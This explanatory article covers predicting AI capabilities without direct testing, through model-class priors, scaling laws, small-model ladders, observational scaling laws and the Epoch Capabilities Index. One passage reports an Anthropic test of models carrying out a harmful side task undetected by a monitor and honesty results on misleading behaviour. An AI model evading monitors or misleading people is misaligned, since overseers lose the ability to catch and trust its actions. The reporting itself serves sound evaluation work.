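# Predicting an AI system's capabilities from its model class, and when testing can be skipped

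## What it means to predict a system from its class

Predicting an AI system's capabilities from its class means estimating what a new model can do, before anyone tests it, from what people already know about similar models. The usual alternative is to run the model on many tasks and grade the results, which takes time and money. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), a modern release comes with scores on more than 40 standard tests. The developer will also have run many of these tests repeatedly during training. Estimates could replace some of this testing, but if they are wrong, a model with a dangerous ability could reach the public untested.

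Suppose a developer has tested a large language model at length and is about to release a smaller, cheaper version trained on the same data with the same methods. The smaller model has fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and took less computation to train. In tests of help with biological weapons, the large model scored below the level at which the developer would add stronger safeguards. The developer can reasonably conclude without new tests that the small model probably would too. Anthropic (2026) reasoned partly in this way about Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October 2026. But the developer cannot conclude that the small model is weaker at every task, and it has learned very little about how the small model will behave when a user presses it to do something harmful.

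A *model class* is a group of models expected to perform alike because they share a developer, a training method, a level of training compute (the total computation used in training) or a period of release. Two models from the same developer form a narrow class, and all the models released in 2026 form a wide one. The *prior* is what an evaluator expects of a model before testing it, stated as a probability distribution. *Direct evaluation* means running the model itself on the tasks in question and grading the results, often with a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A *reference model* is one that has already been evaluated and whose results support a conclusion about another model.

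Scores also depend on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that testers use to bring out a model's abilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A competent model performs poorly when elicitation is poor. If the developer's staff spent two weeks refining prompts for the large model and an afternoon on the small one, part of the gap between the two scores is due to the difference in effort.

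### Capability and propensity

A *capability* is something a model can do, and a *propensity* is something it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For capabilities they use a standard curve from educational testing. A model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

σ(a(θ − b)),

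where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it rises. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability always helps. For propensities, each task has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the chance of success is

A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where A scales the peak to 1. Here success is likely only inside a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, and a model can miss it through too much caution or too little.

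Predicting a system's capabilities from its class relies on the assumption that more ability never makes success less likely. If a large model fails a task because it lacks some ability, and a small model has less of that ability, the small model should fail at least as often. This reasoning doesn't apply to a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, because less of it may be better or worse. Propensities can also change while the model's parameters stay the same. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a set of test items for propensities, testers move a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation.

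Anthropic's results are consistent with this. On MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 and worse than the older Claude Sonnet 5, roughly the reverse of a ranking by ability. But Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the eight kinds of misleading behaviour covered in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Some tests measure capability and propensity together. In one Anthropic test of whether models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time when the monitor could not see the models' written reasoning. Haiku's rate was lower partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts, which reflects capability, and partly because it often declined the side task, which reflects propensity.

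The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, separately lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities that can be sources of risk. It defines a "similar model" as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", where affordances are things like access to tools. That assumption is often well supported for capabilities, but it needs separate evidence for propensities.

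### Combining a prior with a measurement

Evaluators rarely face a pure choice between a prior and a test, because a short test can correct a prior. Suppose that the prior is a bell curve with mean m and variance t², and that a measurement x equals the true score plus a random error of variance s². The best estimate of the true score is then

m + w(x − m), where w = t²/(t² + s²).

As the weight w goes from 0 to 1, the estimate moves from m to the measured value. The weight is larger when systems in the class vary more and when the test is more precise. The remaining variance is ws², which is always less than the test alone would leave.

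Suppose a developer uses its earlier pairs of large and small models to predict a score of 70 for its new small model, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A quick run gives 62, with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what one gets from 140 questions. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 9 and 16, so the weight on the quick run is w = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the estimate is 70 + 0.36 × (62 − 70), or 67.1. Now suppose the developer knew only that the model was recent, and that recent models average 50 on this benchmark with a standard deviation of 20.

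| | Narrow class | Wide class |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean and standard deviation | 70 ± 3 | 50 ± 20 |
| Measurement | 62 ± 4 | 62 ± 4 |
| Weight on the measurement, w | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Estimate and remaining standard deviation | 67.1 ± 2.4 | 61.5 ± 3.9 |

The wide class adds almost nothing, reducing the error only from 4 points to 3.9. The narrow prior provides as much information as about 250 test questions, and the wide one as much as about six. These results depend on t being accurate. If small models stray from the developer's expectation by 10 points rather than 3, the correct weight on the measurement is 0.86 and the estimate should have been 63.1. An evaluator who overestimates how uniform a class is will give too little weight to a surprising measurement.

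Two entries to a 2026 competition on predicting AI test results used a form of this arithmetic suited to right and wrong answers. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their prior the weight of two answers, so after n graded answers with k correct, the prediction is (2m + k)/(2 + n), where m is the prior mean. After 31 answers, the prior has only 6.1% of the weight. For m they used a model's average success rate on other benchmarks when they had enough records, and otherwise the average over all systems, a very wide class, which was 0.507. When they replayed the method on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, these averages did no better than starting every prediction at 50%.

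Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) found the same limit in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* On 277 cases, two priors built only from scores on other benchmarks were worth no graded answers. Their own prior was an estimate that a language model made from the system's name, a few public facts and sample questions. It was worth about four graded answers, though the interval ran from 0 to 10.

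A better prior requires models more closely related to the target. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests using an older version of the same model, the full-precision original of a compressed model, or the base model of a fine-tuned one. *BayesAME* (2026) builds its prior from the scores of several reference models and can give more weight to those most similar to the target, which avoids a strict division between models inside and outside the class.

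### How a prediction can miss

The simplest error is to misjudge the model's general level of capability. The developer expects a score of about 70, but the small model scores 55, and its other scores are also lower than expected by similar amounts.

Predictions can be close to two models' actual scores and still rank the models in the wrong order. If the predicted scores are 66 and 64 and the actual scores are 64 and 66, each prediction is off by only two points but the ranking is reversed. The ranking can also be right when both predictions are 15 points too high, as when models predicted to score 80 and 70 actually score 65 and 55. Order matters to someone choosing between two models, while checking a model against a safety threshold depends on the score itself. Models with close scores are harder to order. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, a method that fills in a model's missing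 scores from the scores it already has. Its predictions ordered 83.8% of pairs of models correctly, and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart.

A prediction can also get the level right but the *capability profile*, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks, wrong. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, draw a comparison with the high jump, where a coach can predict an athlete's next jump better from knowing that the athlete clears two metres than from knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) measures such profiles by rating, from 0 to 5, how much each task demands of each of 18 abilities. A model's level on an ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Among the 15 language models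 profiled in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, newer models generally beat older ones, but not on every ability.

This is probably the most important miss for the developer with the small model, because reducing a model's size weakens its knowledge of facts more than its reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of an organisation's founding year. A model can guess the era from context, but storing the exact year, out of about 500 candidates, still takes about nine bits. The number of facts a model holds therefore grows with its parameter count. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares models of different sizes within the Qwen and LLaMA families and finds that added parameters improve knowledge more than reasoning, and that the gains in knowledge continue to larger sizes.

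The training method can tilt the profile further. Developers often train a small model by distillation, which means teaching it to match the output probabilities of a larger one. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, did this to a model with one billion parameters during mid-training, an intermediate stage on selected text. Reasoning improved, but at no setting did standard distillation beat ordinary training on factual recall. By then the small model had already learned 67% of the facts on which the larger model was most certain and only 5% of those on which it was least certain, so the larger model's guidance was weakest exactly where facts remained to learn. (Later training narrowed the gap, and with larger teachers sometimes reversed it.)

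A model can also do better than its class predicts. In one part of a biology test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than the larger Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, though it struggled to design new sequences from those predictions.

Some predictions concern a date. Under the Commission's code, developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. An error in the predicted capability level also makes the predicted date wrong. If scores rise ten points a year, a five-point error shifts the date by six months, and the shift is larger when progress is slower.

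Finally, a test can be wrong even when the prediction is right. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a benchmark score can move by 1 to 3 points between identical runs and by more than 5 between harnesses, the software that presents the tasks and grades the answers. In the worked example, an extra source of error with a standard deviation of 5 points would cut the weight on the measurement from 0.36 to 0.18. A test may also measure something other than what its name suggests. Microsoft reports that a test of logical reasoning may depend heavily on specialised knowledge, and that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a harder one. A forecast that a model will reason well could therefore seem right or wrong depending on which benchmark the forecaster picked.

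### Why accuracy on average is not enough

Researchers usually summarize a prediction method by its *median absolute error*, the error that half of the predictions stay within. For BenchPress, it is 4.6 points. This gives a rough idea of how a model will score, but it doesn't show how large the other half of the errors are, and a decision to skip a test can depend entirely on the largest ones.

The small model's estimated score is 67.1, with a remaining standard deviation of 2.4 points. Say a true score at least eight points higher would call for stronger safeguards. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true score is that high about once in 2,300 cases. If one prediction in 20 instead has a standard deviation of 15 points, the chance rises to about one in 66, even though the median absolute error barely changes, from 1.6 points to 1.7.

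Real errors look more like the second case. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose medians because a few large misses would have dominated the mean, and they found that the typical error for one model could be about 40 times that for another. BenchPress is unreliable for a model whose profile doesn't closely match that of any model already scored. A model built in a new way is the most likely to lack a close match, and it is also the one whose abilities a developer has most reason to check. The acceptable chance of a miss depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do compared with the effort and expense of the test. Besides a score, testing can show where the model fails and whether it may have seen the questions in training.

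## Predicting a large model from smaller ones and from training compute

A developer planning an expensive training run can first train several small models with the same design and data, then extend the trend in their results to the large one. These models form a very narrow class, because they differ only in size and amount of training. The usual method has two steps, because scale predicts a model's loss much more reliably than its test scores. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words that came next, averaged over a sample.

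A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or training compute. A common form for loss is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as it trains on more text, while E remains however large both become. Researchers estimate the five constants from the small models. They then fit an S-shaped curve that turns loss into accuracy:

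Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The curve is flat at high loss, where models are guessing, and flat again at low loss, where they already answer most questions correctly. To forecast the large model's performance, the developer puts that model's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

Training compute is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, and some researchers use it in place of N and D. Using compute alone is simpler, but it gives the same forecast for a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time with the same compute, even if their losses differ.

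### A ladder of small models

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the task performance of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They predicted from a "ladder" of 16 small training runs, with four model sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. Together these runs took less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute, or 3.2% of the smaller target's compute.

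For the first step they used a separate loss for each test, based on the probability a model gives to the correct answers. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the fitted formula was

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45.

For the 7-billion-parameter model the three terms come to about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.45, which makes a loss of 0.75. The second formula was

Acc = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))),

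which gives an accuracy of about 52%. (These constants are rounded, which shifts the result by a point or two. The forecast from the unrounded constants missed the measured score by 0.6 points.)

| Test | Error for the 7B model, in points | Error for the 13B model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
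| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts for the first four tests were within about 2 points, and those for the other four missed by 6.9 points on average. These errors may make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Bhagia and colleagues left out two other tests with noisy results. Suppose the developer also has a quick test with a standard deviation of 4 points. The formula for combining a prior with a measurement gives the quick test a weight of 0.2 if the forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points, and 0.86 if the forecast has a standard deviation of 10. A ladder forecast should therefore get more weight than the quick test on MMLU,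 but very little weight on ARC-Challenge.

The developer can get some warning of which forecasts will be poor. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each test varied between successive saved versions of their largest ladder model. Tests with more variation tended to have larger errors when the second formula converted loss into accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter target. Changing the kind of loss can also help. Using loss on ordinary web text reduced the ARC-Challenge error for that model from 10.4 points to 0.9, but increased the HellaSwag error from 1.2 to 3.7. However, the developer has to choose which loss to use before seeing the large model's scores.

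Forecasts get worse as the gap in scale grows. When the ladder's compute fell from 3.2% of the target's to 0.1%, the MMLU error rose from 1.3% of the measured score to about 12%. The full ladder's forecasts were still fairly accurate for a third target with 32 billion parameters, although the ladder used only 0.45% of that target's compute. Errors were generally larger, but those on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

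### Average scores and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) applied the two-step method to models built with different recipes. The data covered 11 architectures and 36 model sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. To put the models on one scale, Epoch AI estimated each model's loss from its size and data, then calculated how much compute a well-balanced training run would need to reach that loss. It fitted curves to the weaker models and checked the forecasts against stronger models it had held out, a procedure called backtesting.

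Forecasts of aggregate scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, had a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points when extrapolated to ten times more compute. Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones. The forecasts still beat a simple baseline that used each task's average score.

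Average performance across tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task because a task that improves early can offset one that improves late. For the same reason, a good forecast of the average is of little help in predicting any one ability. A developer worried that a model might help someone make biological weapons needs a forecast for that task, and its error may be large.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

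Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though the model only has to pick from a short list. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why by following individual questions from loss to score, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks.

The logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, follows training compute closely. On ARC-Challenge, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice test allows only the listed answers, so the correct answer's probability is then divided by the total probability of all the listed answers. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer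 has the largest share, which weakens the correlation again.

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2%, one wrong answer 1%, and two others 0.5% each. The correct answer has half of the total, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 4%, just as a scaling law predicted, but it gives the first wrong answer 5%. The correct answer's share of the total is now 40%, and the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting this would require predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

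The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each listed answer and the ideal probability (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the rest). It avoids accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it follows compute more closely than accuracy does. But it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, so it does not recover the predictability lost when the correct answer's probability is divided by the total for the list.

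These correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark score averages over many. If the wrong answers gain and lose probability more or less at random, much of the effect should cancel out. This may be part of why the ladder predicted MMLU and HellaSwag well, which have over 10,000 questions each, and OpenBookQA badly, which has 500. The number of questions can't be the whole explanation, since ARC-Easy has more questions than PIQA and was much harder to predict.

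Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might find scaling laws for the wrong answers too. Bhagia and colleagues had mixed results with a related idea, a loss that accounts for the wrong answers. It predicted accuracy better once they knew the large model's actual loss. But when they had to predict that loss first, the MMLU error for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.6 points to 9.0. The new loss covers such a narrow range that small errors in predicting it cause large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, for example, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%.

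### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Capabilities can also be predicted without using loss. OpenAI did something close to this in 2023, when it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate and noted that results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

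Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, developed the direct approach at Apple. Their formula is

−log(Q) = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0. If α were 0.3, ten times more compute would halve −log(Q), and a model at 50% would be followed by one at about 71%.

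Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. For the main forecasts they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, which is close to the most efficient use of training compute. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The mean absolute error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

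Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average error was above 30 points, probably because they had to estimate seven constants from only 16 finished runs. The Apple formula has two constants and was fitted to many more runs. The forecasts also extrapolated by very different amounts. The OLMo targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, so the Apple result does not show that the direct method would do better at that scale-up.

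The fixed ratio of tokens to parameters also limits the main Apple result. Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The smaller OLMo target, for example, had more than 570. Krajewski and colleagues cover such cases with a second formula that has separate terms for parameters and tokens. Its mean error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, some of which had 160 tokens per parameter.

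### How often the trends hold

Many tasks may not follow a usable trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

They set a demanding standard, counting a task as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, so a flexible curve could describe more than 39% of the tasks. But fitting such a curve once the large model's score is known is easier than predicting the score beforehand.

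Whether scores followed a predictable trend also depended on the setup of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments and followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer therefore can't assume that a task will be predictable in their own setup just because it was in someone else's.

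Some of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. They found no visible scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256 combinations. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

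Forecasts far beyond the data remained unreliable even with careful tuning. Separate estimates of the same law agreed near the data but gave very different values for E, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. This uncertainty can change which of two designs is predicted to perform better at large scale. For two ways of arranging a model's layers, the prediction depended on whether the two fitted laws had to share the same E.

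The 2026 experiments support scaling laws for loss but don't make test scores any easier to predict. Lourie and colleagues instead rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities. On that basis, a developer can pick the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing how a model with that loss will score on any particular test.

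*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to predict irregular trends without choosing a formula. A neural network learns from past training runs how accuracy tends to develop, then extends the accuracy curve of a new run. On 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law. The method starts from the accuracy a model has already shown during training, so it suits a run in progress better than one that hasn't begun.

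### Sudden jumps in ability

Forecasting is hardest when every small model scores near zero. In 2022 researchers described *emergent abilities*, where models do no better than chance on a task until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. If such jumps are common, testing small models won't show what a large one will do.

Later work, which Schaeffer and colleagues summarize, traced many of the jumps to how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time almost never succeeds. At 80% per token it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. The score therefore seems to jump even though accuracy per token improves steadily. Using too few questions can have a similar effect, because a small test can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero.

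Other researchers argue that some jumps in performance are real. In one account, performance on a task becomes predictable only after a model's loss falls below a threshold. Lourie, Hu and Cho also point to tasks on which improvement is still sudden when researchers change how they score the task.

The OLMo models show how much the format of a test can matter. In their main experiments, Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer, and even small models made measurable progress. When the model had to reply with a letter such as A or B, accuracy stayed at chance until around step 70,000 of training for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the larger one, then rose rapidly. For each model, the rise came at the same point on every test. The models had probably learned much of the material before they learned to use the lettered format.

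The ladder models were too small to show this jump. Bhagia and colleagues did predict final MMLU scores in the lettered format to within 0.4 points, but only by using results from the target models' own training. For the smaller target, they used results up to about halfway through, by which point the developer has already paid for much of the run.

Delphi, a set of models from the open research project Marin, shows that a model's loss can be predicted accurately even when its benchmark accuracy is not. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team published a forecast of the final loss of its largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, before training it. The forecast was correct to within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. The model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, but a standard scaling law fitted to the smaller models' accuracy predicted roughly half that, about 12 or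 13 points too low.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made that comparison and found a way to get a signal from models that score near zero. They give the model part of a correct solution and vary how much of it the model sees. Even weak models then solve some problems, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. Apart from an adjustable floor and ceiling, the formula is

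accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help. The small models supply results at many values of H, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. The formula assumes that a given amount of help is always worth the same multiple of compute, which was roughly true in their data.

For Delphi, the help came from a stronger model that had the solution and influenced each choice of token. The formula, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. Across five model families and three difficult benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law. The standard law's worst forecast, based on two small Qwen2.5 models, was near 100% for a model that scored 12%. The hinted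 forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

These results suggest that a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero, so a finer measurement can make at least some jumps predictable. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics. The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem and repeated training runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one run at each level of compute for Delphi, instead of averaging up to three, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

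### Changes to the recipe

All the ladder experiments keep the training data, architecture and training method the same from the smallest model to the largest. Changing any of these can make the forecast wrong. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on general web text alone, general knowledge and common sense still improved predictably, but scores on mathematics and code fell to about chance. The two sets used comparable compute, so compute alone could not have predicted the difference. Krajewski and colleagues did not test other architectures, such as models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

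Most ladders also stop at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further on examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to make it follow instructions and reason better. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well pretraining compute predicts scores after these later stages in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of public models from many developers, so the comparison is much less controlled than a ladder.

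For each level of training compute, one study estimated a practical ceiling, the score that 98% of models do not exceed. It fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, the ceiling for a given amount of compute kept rising. Two models on the same side of a legal compute threshold could therefore differ greatly in mathematics because one is a year newer.

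Later training affects some abilities more than others. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a harder, knowledge-heavy version of MMLU, but well below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A ladder of pretrained models should therefore predict a finished model's knowledge better than its reasoning. Even where the ceiling is stable, it only indicates what a good developer could achieve with a given amount of compute, and a particular model may score far below it.

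Scores also depend on how much computing time a model gets for each answer. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cases where a model makes several attempts at a programming problem and passes if any of them works. The mean error was 2.8 points on held-out combinations of larger models and more attempts. Many recent models instead use extra time to reason at length before giving a single answer, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning. To forecast the gain from this, a developer would have to give the small models the same training and reasoning time, and some of them may be too weak to benefit from either.

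## Predicting missing test scores from scores already measured

A finished model's scores reflect all of its training, including the later stages, whose effects are hard to predict from pretraining compute. A developer can therefore run a few tests on the model and use the results to estimate its scores on others. This requires a table of public scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The new model's row is mostly empty, and the other rows show which benchmarks' scores are usually correlated.

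### Why scores on different tests move together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. For each benchmark in their collection, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark whose scores correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation with this best match was 0.97, and for 127 of 132 benchmarks it was at least 0.85, ignoring sign. Some of these correlations mean very little because they come from so few models that almost any two tests would appear closely related. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of collecting information from the web, correlate at 0.99, but only five models, all frontier models, had scores on both.

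Scores on different tests correlate partly because the tests require overlapping skills. A hard maths problem and a hard programming problem both take a long chain of correct steps. More training compute and better data also tend to improve many abilities at once. The strength of the correlation also depends on which models are included. If a table includes both a model with one billion parameters and the best model of its year, the best model will score higher on nearly every test, and this alone makes the scores correlate. Correlations can be much weaker among models of similar strength, which are often the ones a developer wants to compare.

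Suppose every benchmark measured the same ability, and they differed only in average score and in how strongly scores respond to that ability. Then one multiplication would give every cell in the table:

score of model m on benchmark b − average score on b ≈ u_m × v_b,

where u_m is the model's ability and v_b is the benchmark's responsiveness. A table with this structure has rank 1. Adding a second product of the same kind gives rank 2, which allows two equally strong models to differ, one being better at coding and the other at maths. A table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks has 11,172 cells, but a rank-2 description needs only two numbers for each row and each column, or 434 in all.

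Principal component analysis finds the sets of numbers that best reproduce a complete table of scores and measures how much of the variation each set accounts for. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite two earlier results of this kind. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks.

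### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law covers one family of models, because another family may get more or less ability from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to combine families. They placed a short list of capability numbers, S, between compute and performance. For model m in family f,

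S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f,

logit(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α,

where C_m is training compute and E_m is the model's error rate on the task to be predicted. The logit of a proportion p is log(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the S-shaped logistic function. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. The constants β and α depend only on the task, so models from every family can help to estimate them. The second equation doesn't use compute at all, which makes it suitable for models whose developers keep their compute secret.

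Ruan and colleagues took S from the scores of 77 pretrained models in 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three accounted for about 97%, with the second weighted towards maths and coding and the third towards programming. Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of variation that a formula accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.)

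They then fitted the second equation to weak models and used it to predict strong ones. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over many steps, from scores on simpler tests. Programming ability mattered most. GPT-4 was already public, so this was a test on held-out data and not a forecast. They also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from small models. A single model family usually has only three to five sizes, and none of them may fall within the sharp rise in an ability. Dozens of models from different families fill in that part of the curve.

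*Sloth* (2025) brings model size and training data back into the prediction. It assumes that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine a model's scores on 12 benchmarks. Families differ in how efficiently they turn parameters and training tokens into skills, but the link between skills and scores is the same for all of them, so a developer needs fewer models from the target's family.

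### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A *capability index* reduces a model's scores on many benchmarks to a single number for general ability. The main public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and uses the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is now the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the curve from educational testing again, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task.

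Ho and colleagues estimate a capability, C_m, of 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4, the formula gives about 15% for GPT-4o, 78% for o3 and 86% for GPT-5. On a benchmark this steep, an error of 0.1 in C_m, which is less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, moves a predicted score near 50% by 10 points.

The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took both their tests. This is why the index can cover many years, even though most single benchmarks become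 too easy soon after release.

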